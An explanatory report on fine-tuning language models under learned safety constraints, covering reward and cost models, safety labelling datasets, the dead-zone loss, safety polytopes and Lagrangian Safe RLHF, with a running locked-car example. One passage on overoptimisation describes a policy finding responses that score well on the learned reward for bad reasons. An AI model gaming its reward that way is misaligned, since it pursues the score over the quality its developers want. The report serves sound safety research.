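# Learning Safety Constraints from Human Feedback When Fine-Tuning Language Models

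## Fine-tuning from human judgements, and what a constraint adds

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of the fine-tuning data comes from human judgements, in which people pick the best of several responses or mark a single response safe or unsafe.

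Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, turns these judgements into one score and trains the model to raise it. A constrained version uses two scores. It trains the model to maximize a reward, which measures helpfulness, while keeping a cost, which measures harm, under a limit that the developer sets.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A user sends a prompt, $x$, and the model returns a response, $y$. The model generates the response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that chooses actions. A language model is a policy in this sense, since it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

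Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car and, to keep the arithmetic short, the model can give only three responses. Response A is a refusal. Response B gives lawful help, such as calling a locksmith who will check who owns the car. Response C gives instructions that a thief could use. The numbers in this example are invented and stay the same throughout the report.

| Response | Reward | Safety label | Cost | Probability under the reference model |
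|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | 0 | safe | −2 | 1/3 |
| B: lawful help | 2 | safe | −1 | 1/3 |
| C: instructions fit for theft | 3 | unsafe | +2 | 1/3 |

The safety label is a person's judgement of the whole response. Two networks trained on human judgements produce the reward and the cost, and a cost of zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe. The reference model is the model before this stage of training.

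C has the highest reward because the reward stands for helpfulness alone, and C tells the user the most. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the starker example of a prompt asking how to become a serial killer. They want annotators to record both that the fuller response is more helpful and that the refusal is more harmless.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

Fine-tuning usually starts with demonstrations, which are good responses that people write to a set of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to those responses. Its weakness, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), is that the model learns to reproduce prepared answers but does not always learn which answers people find good. Comparisons between answers provide that information, and they are often easier to give, because a person can recognise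 a better answer without being able to write one.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, laid out the sequence that later work mostly follows. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine responses each, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. A second network, the reward model, learned from those pairs to assign a single number, $R(x,y)$, to any prompt $x$ and response $y$.

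The link between the numbers and the pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in points between two players predicting how often one beats the other. In the locked-car example, B scores 2 more than A for helpfulness, so people should prefer B on that measure about 88% of the time. They should prefer C to B, a gap of 1, about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is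 the one they rejected.

The formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Rewards of 10, 12 and 13 would predict the same choices as 0, 2 and 3, so comparisons leave the level of the reward undetermined. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the demonstrations averaged zero. An arbitrary level does no harm when the aim is to maximise a quantity, but keeping a quantity under a limit requires a meaningful level. The safety labels supply one by placing each response on one side or the other of a fixed boundary.

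The scores are also noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are well above chance, and the scores are good enough to train on, but they are far from a reliable measure of quality.

### Training the policy, and holding it back

With a reward model in hand, one could train the policy to make the expected reward as large as possible. The trouble is that the reward model has seen only certain kinds of response, and a policy that hunts for high scores will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Researchers call this overoptimisation: the learned score keeps improving after the quality it stands for has stopped. The common remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

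$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Both expectations are taken over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so taking the logarithm splits the penalty into a sum with one term per token, which is how Ouyang and colleagues applied it.

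Policy-gradient methods do the training. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update raises the probability of its tokens if the score beat expectations and lowers it if the score fell short. Written out without the KL term, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $b$ is the reward one would have expected. Ouyang and colleagues used a version called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. It worked. Their contractors preferred the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

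In the locked car example, this procedure ends up training the policy away from the lawful answer, B. The three responses start out equally likely, with an average reward of 1.67. A's reward is below that average, B's is slightly above it and C's is well above it, so the first updates make both B and C more likely. As C becomes more common, the average rises. Once it passes 2, B is below average too, and training starts to make it less likely. Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up giving C every time.

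The penalty weakens this result but does not reverse it. The best policy under the penalised objective is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, it gives C a probability of 0.705, B 0.259 and A 0.035. With $\beta = 10$, a much heavier penalty, C still leads with 0.378. No value of $\beta$ puts B ahead, because the reference model gives B and C the same probability and C has the higher reward. Even the heaviest penalty can only return the policy to the reference model, which produces C a third of the time. Real starting points can be worse. Dai and colleagues began from the Alpaca-7B model, and people judged 53% of its responses to their test prompts harmful.

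One could lower C's reward by asking the people making comparisons to weigh harm as well. But somebody then has to decide how a single number should reflect every conflict between helpfulness and harm. Ouyang and colleagues left this problem for later. In training, they prioritized helpfulness when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but in their final evaluation they asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

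### The constrained decision process

A constraint states the second requirement separately. The mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which extends the ordinary Markov decision process of reinforcement learning. In the ordinary version, an agent finds itself in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the state and the action. It seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ and a threshold $d$:

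$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. There can be several costs, each with its own threshold.

A language model fits this description with little forcing. The state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so chance enters only through the policy's own draws. The episode ends when the response does. Dai and colleagues set the reward and the cost to zero at every token except the last, where the reward model and the cost model score the finished text. With $\gamma = 1$ the sums collapse to those two scores, and the problem becomes

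$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

If the threshold is zero in the locked-car example, the constraint forbids both a policy that always gives C, which has an expected cost of 2, and the KL-penalised policy with $\beta = 1$, which has an expected cost of 1.08. It allows a policy that always gives B, which has an expected cost of −1.

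Treating each response as one episode matches how people label, since they give a single verdict on a finished text. It fits conversations less well, because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns that each look innocent. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore models the interaction as never ending and discounts what comes later. The simpler episode is still reasonable when people label single responses, because they have not judged the conversation as a whole.

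Constrained problems differ from ordinary ones in two ways that matter for language models. In an ordinary decision process, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, and it is optimal from every starting point. Neither is guaranteed once there is a constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example. An agent that starts on the left can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main objective and loses 1 on the constrained one. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected score on the constrained objective must not be negative.

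If the agent starts on the left three times in four, always moving breaks the constraint and never moving earns an average of 0.25. Moving a third of the time earns 0.5 and meets the limit exactly. If the agent started on the left only half the time, it could move every time without breaking the constraint.

A random policy is no problem for a language model, which already samples its tokens. The starting distribution needs more care because it is the mix of prompts, so the best policy under a limit on expected cost depends on which prompts the developer happened to train on.

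### Where the idea came from

Constrained decision processes come from engineering and are older than language models. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within bounds. An engineer can write formulas for these quantities, but nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph is harmful.

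Methods for learning an objective from people's choices developed separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, with an assumed 10% chance that a person answers at random, to fit a single reward that combined everything people wanted into one score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward.

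Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how to infer an unwritten constraint from demonstrations when the reward is known. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, but if drivers on a certain road never exceed 100 even though they would gain by going faster, there is probably a speed limit. For each candidate constraint, their method calculates how often an unconstrained agent would violate it. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, it picks the one the agent would violate most often. This means the method can't infer the speed limit if even one driver in the data exceeds it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on this method, but good demonstrations remain hard to obtain. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based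 Constraint Inference*, give this as a reason to learn the constraint from comparisons and safety labels instead.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave the fullest early argument for treating safety as a constraint. They wanted to separate the reward for the task from the costs for what the agent must avoid. They observed that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and a threshold expresses that directly. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the designer choose the fine, whereas in the constrained version the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the fine until the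 car meets it.

Ray and colleagues also addressed the objection that constraints may only move the problem of stating what people want from the reward to the cost, since somebody still has to specify the cost and a badly specified one gives an unsafe agent. They answered that any technique that learns a reward from human data can learn a cost too. They conjectured that a learned cost would also carry over between tasks better than a reward does, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

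This answer only partly meets the objection, because a cost learned from people includes their mistakes. The experiments didn't settle it either, because the simulated robots worked under hand-written costs, typically 1 for an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's post listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem. Dai and colleagues worked on this problem for language models four years later, and Banerjee (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, described the constrained decision process as a common way to formalise safety in fine-tuning.

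## From safe and unsafe labels to a cost function

Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on safety labels and on comparisons, in which a person picks the more harmful of two responses to the same prompt. The comparisons rank responses by harm, and the labels show where in that ranking responses become unsafe.

### How people make the labels

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described the annotation scheme that Dai and colleagues followed. The scheme started with opening questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Alpaca-7B generated several responses to each question, with a sampling setting that made them more varied. Questions averaged 14 words and responses 61.

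An annotator first checks a question-response pair against 14 categories of harm. The categories are hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial politics, misinformation, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse and child abuse. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Annotators then see several responses to one question, along with their safety labels, and rank them separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Safe responses must rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness. An annotator who thinks a label is wrong can flag it for the research team to check.

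The label applies to the question and response together, so a hostile question can still have a safe answer. In the locked-car example, B is safe even if the user is a thief, because a locksmith who checks who owns the car won't help them steal it. A filter that looked only for harmful wording in the question might reject it before the model could give that answer.

The first release of BeaverTails has 30,207 question–response pairs, each labelled by one annotator. The larger release has 99,734 distinct pairs, with an average of 3.34 annotators each. "Unsafe" labels make up 57% of the first release and 55% of the larger one, so a cost model has plenty of examples of both safe and unsafe responses.

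For their own data, Dai and colleagues hired annotators through a local firm. They tested about 200 candidates against an answer key they had written and kept the 70 who matched it at least 90% of the time. The firm checked each finished batch, then the researchers sampled at least a tenth of it and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. They thought requiring 100% agreement would be unrealistic and too expensive, and it might have added their own biases to the data. They still had some influence on the labels because they wrote the test used to select annotators. Each round of data took about two weeks to annotate and another week to check, and the annotation cost about $70,000 in total.

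*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the scheme to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. Its dataset has labels for 265,000 question–response pairs. The 28 annotators worked jointly with an AI system, so the labels are not purely human judgements. The researchers credit this joint work with making the labels more consistent.

### Asking one question or two

Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme on the responses from their first round, asking annotators which response was better overall. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on this question, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. Random choices would agree half the time, so these gains of five to seven points are larger than they look. The researchers' approval rate for the annotations also fell below 80% on the overall question,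 whereas the annotators passed the 90% check on the separate questions.

This is probably because annotators answering the overall question must each decide how much usefulness should count against harm. In the locked-car example, two people can agree on how useful and harmful B and C are and still disagree on which is better.

BeaverTails annotators also answered separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, but they agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as Dai and colleagues found for the single overall question. The datasets differ in their annotators and responses, so this doesn't refute the result, but it suggests that separating the questions doesn't guarantee high agreement. Annotators agreed on the safety label much more often, 81.68% of the time, and the remaining disagreements are partly errors and partly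 real differences of opinion.

Models trained on separate judgements did better too. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues collected both separate and single preferences for the same responses and fine-tuned three models on each kind. For the model built on Llama 2, the harmlessness win rate against its starting point was 94.0% with separate preferences and 88.6% with single ones. For the oldest of the three models, the rates were almost equal, at 86.5% and 86.1%. But Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF with the single preferences and constrained training with the separate ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from separating the preferences.

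### What a binary label leaves out

A safety label contains one bit of information, so it does not record how bad an unsafe response is, why it is unsafe or which part makes it unsafe.

PKU-SafeRLHF sorts harm into three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires authorities or professionals to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups, lasts a long time and requires a national or international response. A binary label marks all three as unsafe. Severity is also harder to learn than safety. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on these labels distinguished safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy, but it identified only 47% of the minor cases.

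Annotators assess each response for 14 categories of harm and label it "unsafe" if it poses a risk in any of them. A risk under "controversial topics, politics" therefore produces the same label as one under terrorism or child abuse. The datasets keep the categories, but the cost model trains only on the final label and the harmlessness comparisons.

A single label for a whole response doesn't show which words made it unsafe. Dai and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the ideal murder weapon. Their first fine-tuned model declined to answer, then suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then declined again. The response as a whole is unsafe, although someone who read only the first sentence would call it safe. Identifying the unsafe words requires either finer labels or a method for dividing a single label among the words.

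### Turning the judgements into a loss

The cost model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $C(x,y)$. Dai and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, the model from which Alpaca-7B was made. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula, as for a reward model, except that the response that "wins" a comparison is the more harmful one. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the comparison term is

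$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big).$$

It is small when the more harmful response has a much higher cost.

To use the labels as well, Dai and colleagues imagine a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and they set its cost to zero. Calling a response unsafe then amounts to saying that it is more harmful than $y_0$. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of that judgement is

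$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

The probability that a person calls the response safe is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Writing $s = +1$ for an unsafe response and $s = -1$ for a safe one covers both cases with $\sigma(s \cdot C(x,y))$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, since only its cost enters the formula. The full loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big),$$

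and training minimises its average over all pairs.

Going by the label terms alone, a response's cost is the log-odds that a person would call it unsafe. A cost of 2 predicts an 88% chance of an unsafe label, a cost of 0 predicts 50%, and a cost of −2 predicts 12%. The comparison term uses the same scale, which is right only if comparing two real responses is about as error-prone as comparing one with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

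In the locked-car example, A costs −2, B costs −1 and C costs 2. The three possible pairs have these comparison terms:

- B more harmful than A, a gap of 1: $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.31$
- C more harmful than B, a gap of 3: $-\log\sigma(3) = 0.05$
- C more harmful than A, a gap of 4: $-\log\sigma(4) = 0.02$

Their average is 0.13. Adding 5 to every cost changes neither the gaps nor this average, but it changes the label terms a great deal.

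| Response | Safety label | Cost | Label term | Cost plus 5 | Label term after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | safe | −2 | 0.13 | 3 | 3.05 |
| B: lawful help | safe | −1 | 0.31 | 4 | 4.02 |
| C: instructions fit for theft | unsafe | 2 | 0.13 | 7 | 0.001 |

Each pair contains two responses, so the label terms add 0.38 to the average loss with the original costs and 4.71 with the raised ones. The total rises from 0.50 to 4.84. The comparison loss is the same for both sets of costs, so training only on comparisons would not favor either one. But with a threshold of zero, a policy that always gives B meets the limit under the original costs and breaks it under the raised ones.

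Three labels still don't determine the costs exactly. Adding any constant between −2 and +1 to every cost keeps all three responses on the correct side of zero, and lowering every cost by about 0.7 would make the loss slightly smaller. Labels on responses close to the boundary narrow this range, but people also find it hardest to agree on those responses.

### What happens without the labels

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on first-round comparisons alone. It predicted 69.5% of comparisons correctly but only 55.4% of safety labels, little better than guessing. The costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. When they added the label terms, the model predicted 74.47% of comparisons and 95.62% of labels correctly, although its accuracy on labels was lower in later rounds.

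Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can be different for every prompt. Labelling a few responses afterwards would therefore not be enough to put the zero in the right place for all prompts. Suppose a second prompt asks for a bread recipe and all the responses are harmless. Comparisons don't determine whether these recipes should cost less than instructions for theft. One could add 5 to the cost of every recipe, leave the locked-car costs alone, and fit the comparisons equally well. The labels remove this freedom because they tie every prompt to the same zero.

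The labels also improved accuracy on the comparisons by about five points. This may be partly because safe responses must rank above unsafe ones. When a pair has one of each, the labels determine the ranking, so a model that predicts labels well gets the comparison right.

The position of the zero also has some support from outside the training data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues asked annotators to grade responses for safety and counted grades of 3 or lower as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, matching this cutoff, and lower grades went with higher costs. So the cost model's scores tracked severity to some degree, presumably because annotators had ranked unsafe responses against one another.

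### A cost model or a plain classifier

Dai and colleagues tried dropping the comparisons and using an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, but this improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did. The labels alone fix the classifier's zero, so its raw output, before conversion to a probability, is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones, like the cost model's.

In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues trained 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used either the average or the maximum of their probabilities as the cost. GPT-4 then compared each fine-tuned model with the original Alpaca-7B.

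| Cost used in constrained training | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

The average is flawed because a response that is certainly unsafe in one category and clear in the rest gets a cost of only 1/14, or 0.07, while a milder response that touches on three categories can get three times that. Ji and colleagues found that the number of categories an annotator marks doesn't rise in step with how harmful the response is.

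Taking the maximum avoids this, but a probability can't exceed 1, so a bad response and a terrible one get nearly the same cost. Comparisons show which is worse. In roughly 85% of the about 31,000 pairs in Dai and colleagues' first round, both responses had the same label, so the labels alone couldn't show this. A policy that starts out giving mostly unsafe answers to some prompts needs that information, because it has to learn that a less harmful answer is an improvement.

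These experiments are good evidence that a cost model is a better training signal than a simple classifier, but they don't fully isolate the effect of the comparisons. The BeaverTails classifiers were trained on different data, and because they output probabilities between 0 and 1, their costs also differ from the cost model's in scale and in where the boundary lies. The test with raw classifier outputs is fairer, and the cost model did better there too.

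### Correct order, wrong average

A constraint on expected cost depends on the size of every cost. Li and colleagues argue that the standard loss therefore has a serious weakness, because a cost model trained with it can rank every response correctly, put each on the correct side of zero, and still give the wrong average cost.

In the locked-car example, suppose the cost of C were 6 instead of 2. The order of the responses and their labels would stay the same. But the reference model, which gives each response a third of the time, would have an expected cost of 1 instead of −0.33. With a threshold of zero, it would break the limit that it meets under the original costs.

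Li and colleagues think the learned cost is typically too low on average. They work mainly on robots, where accidents cluster. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to be in a bad position and to hit more, so a few episodes have very high total costs (a heavy-tailed distribution). The standard loss tends to produce costs spread more evenly around the middle, which lowers the average. A policy trained up to the limit on the learned cost then exceeds the limit on the true cost.

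The tests used simulations that record the true cost, mostly a count of collisions, and used that cost in place of human annotators to answer 20,000 queries. On three navigation tasks, policies trained with the standard loss all exceeded the true limit.

| Task | True limit | True cost with the standard loss | True cost with the method of Li and colleagues | True cost when training on the true cost |
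|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

On the Button task, the standard cost model was slightly more accurate than the paper's (82% against 80%). Its average learned cost was just below zero, so the constraint appeared to be met, but the true cost was more than a quarter over the limit. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a learned constraint is in the right place. On one of three walking and running tasks, however, the standard loss kept the true cost at 4.91, within the limit of 5.

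### The dead zone and the signal-to-noise term

To correct the average, Li and colleagues change the label term for unsafe responses from $-\log\sigma(C)$ to

$$-\log \sigma(C - \delta), \qquad \delta > 0.$$

The term for safe responses does not change. In effect, an unsafe response now has to be worse than an imaginary response of cost $\delta$, while a safe one still has to be better than an imaginary response of cost zero. They call the gap between these two costs a dead zone. With $\delta = 1$, the label term for response C in the locked-car example rises from 0.13 to 0.31, and the pull towards a higher cost is more than twice as strong.

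Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe case ends up with a higher cost under this loss than under the standard one, and they conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier tail. The proof supports a weaker conclusion. It follows each unsafe cost separately under the label term, leaving out the comparisons and the network that links the costs of different cases. Under those conditions, the difference between the two costs approaches $\delta$ as training goes on, so the dead zone adds roughly the same amount to every unsafe cost. That raises the average, as intended, but does not widen the gap between the worst cases and the less severe ones.

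The size of $\delta$ therefore matters a lot. In the simulations, a $\delta$ of 1 worked best, 0.1 made little difference, and 2 made the policy too cautious. During policy training, Li and colleagues collect a small number of new labels and adjust $\delta$ until the share of cases with a positive cost matches the share labelled unsafe. Without these new labels, the true cost on the Goal task was 22.70, over the limit of 20.

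Their other addition deals with costs that are too close together. If one divided all three costs in the locked-car example by ten, the order and the labels would be unchanged, but the part of the policy update that comes from the cost would shrink to a tenth. To keep costs spread out, they add

$$-\zeta\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{H},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ is the variance of the costs in a batch, $H$ is the entropy of the comparison results (a measure of how mixed they are) and $\zeta$ sets the weight. They call this a signal-to-noise loss, with the variance as signal and the entropy as noise. The justification is an inequality in which a larger variance raises the maximum possible size of the cost gradient. Raising a maximum doesn't guarantee a larger gradient, so the experiments have to carry the argument. On the Goal task, the term raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4 at about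 the same cost. With ten times the weight, the return collapsed to 6.5.

Li and colleagues also ran what they call a preliminary test on language. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on the data of Dai and colleagues, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their method's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues. For helpfulness, the win rates were 80.7% and 79.4%. The result is promising, but it doesn't test the argument about averages. The average learned costs were almost the same, −3.03 for their method and −2.97 for Safe RLHF, both well below zero, and there was no true cost to compare them with. The improvement could come from the dead zone, the wider spread of costs or something else in the training.

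### Whether text has a true cost

In the robot experiments, the "true cost" is a number that the simulator records. The term is harder to define when the only ground truth is a set of safe and unsafe labels.

The cost can be the label itself, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The average cost is then the violation rate as judged by people. This cost can't be heavy-tailed, because it has only two values. Alternatively, the true cost can be defined as the log-odds that people call a response unsafe, which the label terms estimate. The log-odds can be extreme, but this means only that nearly everyone agrees on the label. A crude insult might have a higher cost than subtly dangerous medical advice because annotators recognise the insult more reliably.

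Harm may well be heavy-tailed. One response that helps someone make a weapon could do more damage than a million rude ones. To express that as a cost, somebody has to decide how much worse it is. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF rank harms but don't quantify the differences between them, and the average cost depends heavily on whether minor, moderate and severe harm are assigned costs of 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100. Neither binary labels nor a dead zone that treats all unsafe responses alike can determine these values.

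The objection still holds in a weaker form. The average of a learned cost depends on choices in the loss that can't be checked against the labels. Under the label terms alone, for instance, a dead zone of 1 moves the zero from responses that 50% of people would call unsafe to responses that 41% would. A developer may want to place the boundary more cautiously, but doing so doesn't measure harm more accurately. Li and colleagues calibrated against the share of unsafe labels, which people can check.

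### Several constraints at once

All of these methods compress every kind of harm into one number. Chen, As and Krause, in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), instead learn several constraints together from labelled data. Their method, called SaP (for "safety polytope"), works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They take the activations at the last token of a sentence, where these can reflect everything before it, and convert them into a list of features $z$. A sentence is safe if it satisfies every one of $K$ linear constraints:

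$$\varphi_k \cdot z \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each constraint divides feature space with a flat boundary and allows only one side. The region that satisfies all the constraints is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, like a cube. Training fits both the directions $\varphi_k$ and the thresholds $\xi_k$.

Suppose there are only two features and the constraints are $z_1 \le 1$ and $z_2 \le 1$. Sentences at (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9) are safe, while those at (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) each break one constraint. No straight line can separate the safe sentences from the unsafe ones, but the two constraints together do, and we can tell from them which limit each unsafe sentence breaks.

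A label doesn't specify which constraint an unsafe sentence should break, so the method must infer this. The training described in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) requires safe examples to lie inside every boundary by a set margin and unsafe examples to lie outside at least one by the same margin. Another term encourages the examples to spread across the constraints, since otherwise one constraint might detect all the unsafe ones. Chen, As and Krause then use interpretability tools, which relate a network's internals to human concepts, to match individual constraints with kinds of harm. This could recover some of the reasons that a binary label leaves out, but the labels don't guarantee that each constraint will correspond to a category a person would recognise.

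The polytope is similar to a cost model, because we can define the cost of a sentence as the largest value of $\varphi_k \cdot z - \xi_k$ over all the constraints. This cost is positive if the sentence breaks any constraint and zero or negative otherwise, so zero again marks the boundary. A cost model is a full neural network and can also learn a complicated boundary, so the polytope's main advantage is that it keeps the constraints separate.

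Dai and colleagues train the policy against the cost, whereas SaP leaves the language model's weights unchanged and steers unsafe outputs back into the safe region as the model generates them. SaP evaluates each output separately and needs no average. But it depends on the activations of one model. Fine-tuning that model would change the activations, and the constraints might no longer fit.

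## Reinforcement learning under an average-cost limit

Safe RLHF uses the cost model to train the policy. It looks for the policy with the highest reward, after the KL penalty, among those whose average cost is at or below the threshold $d$. Dai and colleagues first wanted every response to meet the limit, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter rule. Policy-gradient training can only raise an expected score, so the limit has to become part of that score.

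### A price on harm

The Lagrangian method charges the policy for average cost above the threshold, at a rate $\lambda$, the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The constrained problem is equivalent to $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda)$. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy meets the limit, $\lambda = 0$ minimizes $L$, leaving the original objective. Maximizing over policies therefore selects the best policy that meets the limit.

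Algorithms usually work in the opposite order, $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. They fix $\lambda$, look for the best policy for that value, and then adjust $\lambda$. This is convenient because the inner problem has no constraint and is just ordinary RLHF with $R - \lambda C$ as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier $\lambda$ a "learned price of constraint violation". The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and can fall once the policy is safely within it.

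### The best policy at a given price

Since the inner problem is ordinary RLHF, the formula for the best KL-penalised policy carries over with the new reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{e^{(R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y))/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. In the locked-car example with $\beta = 1$, the three responses get weights of $e^{2\lambda}$ for A, $e^{2+\lambda}$ for B and $e^{3-2\lambda}$ for C.

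| $\lambda$ | A: refuses | B: lawful help | C: fit for theft | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 2.64 | 1.08 |
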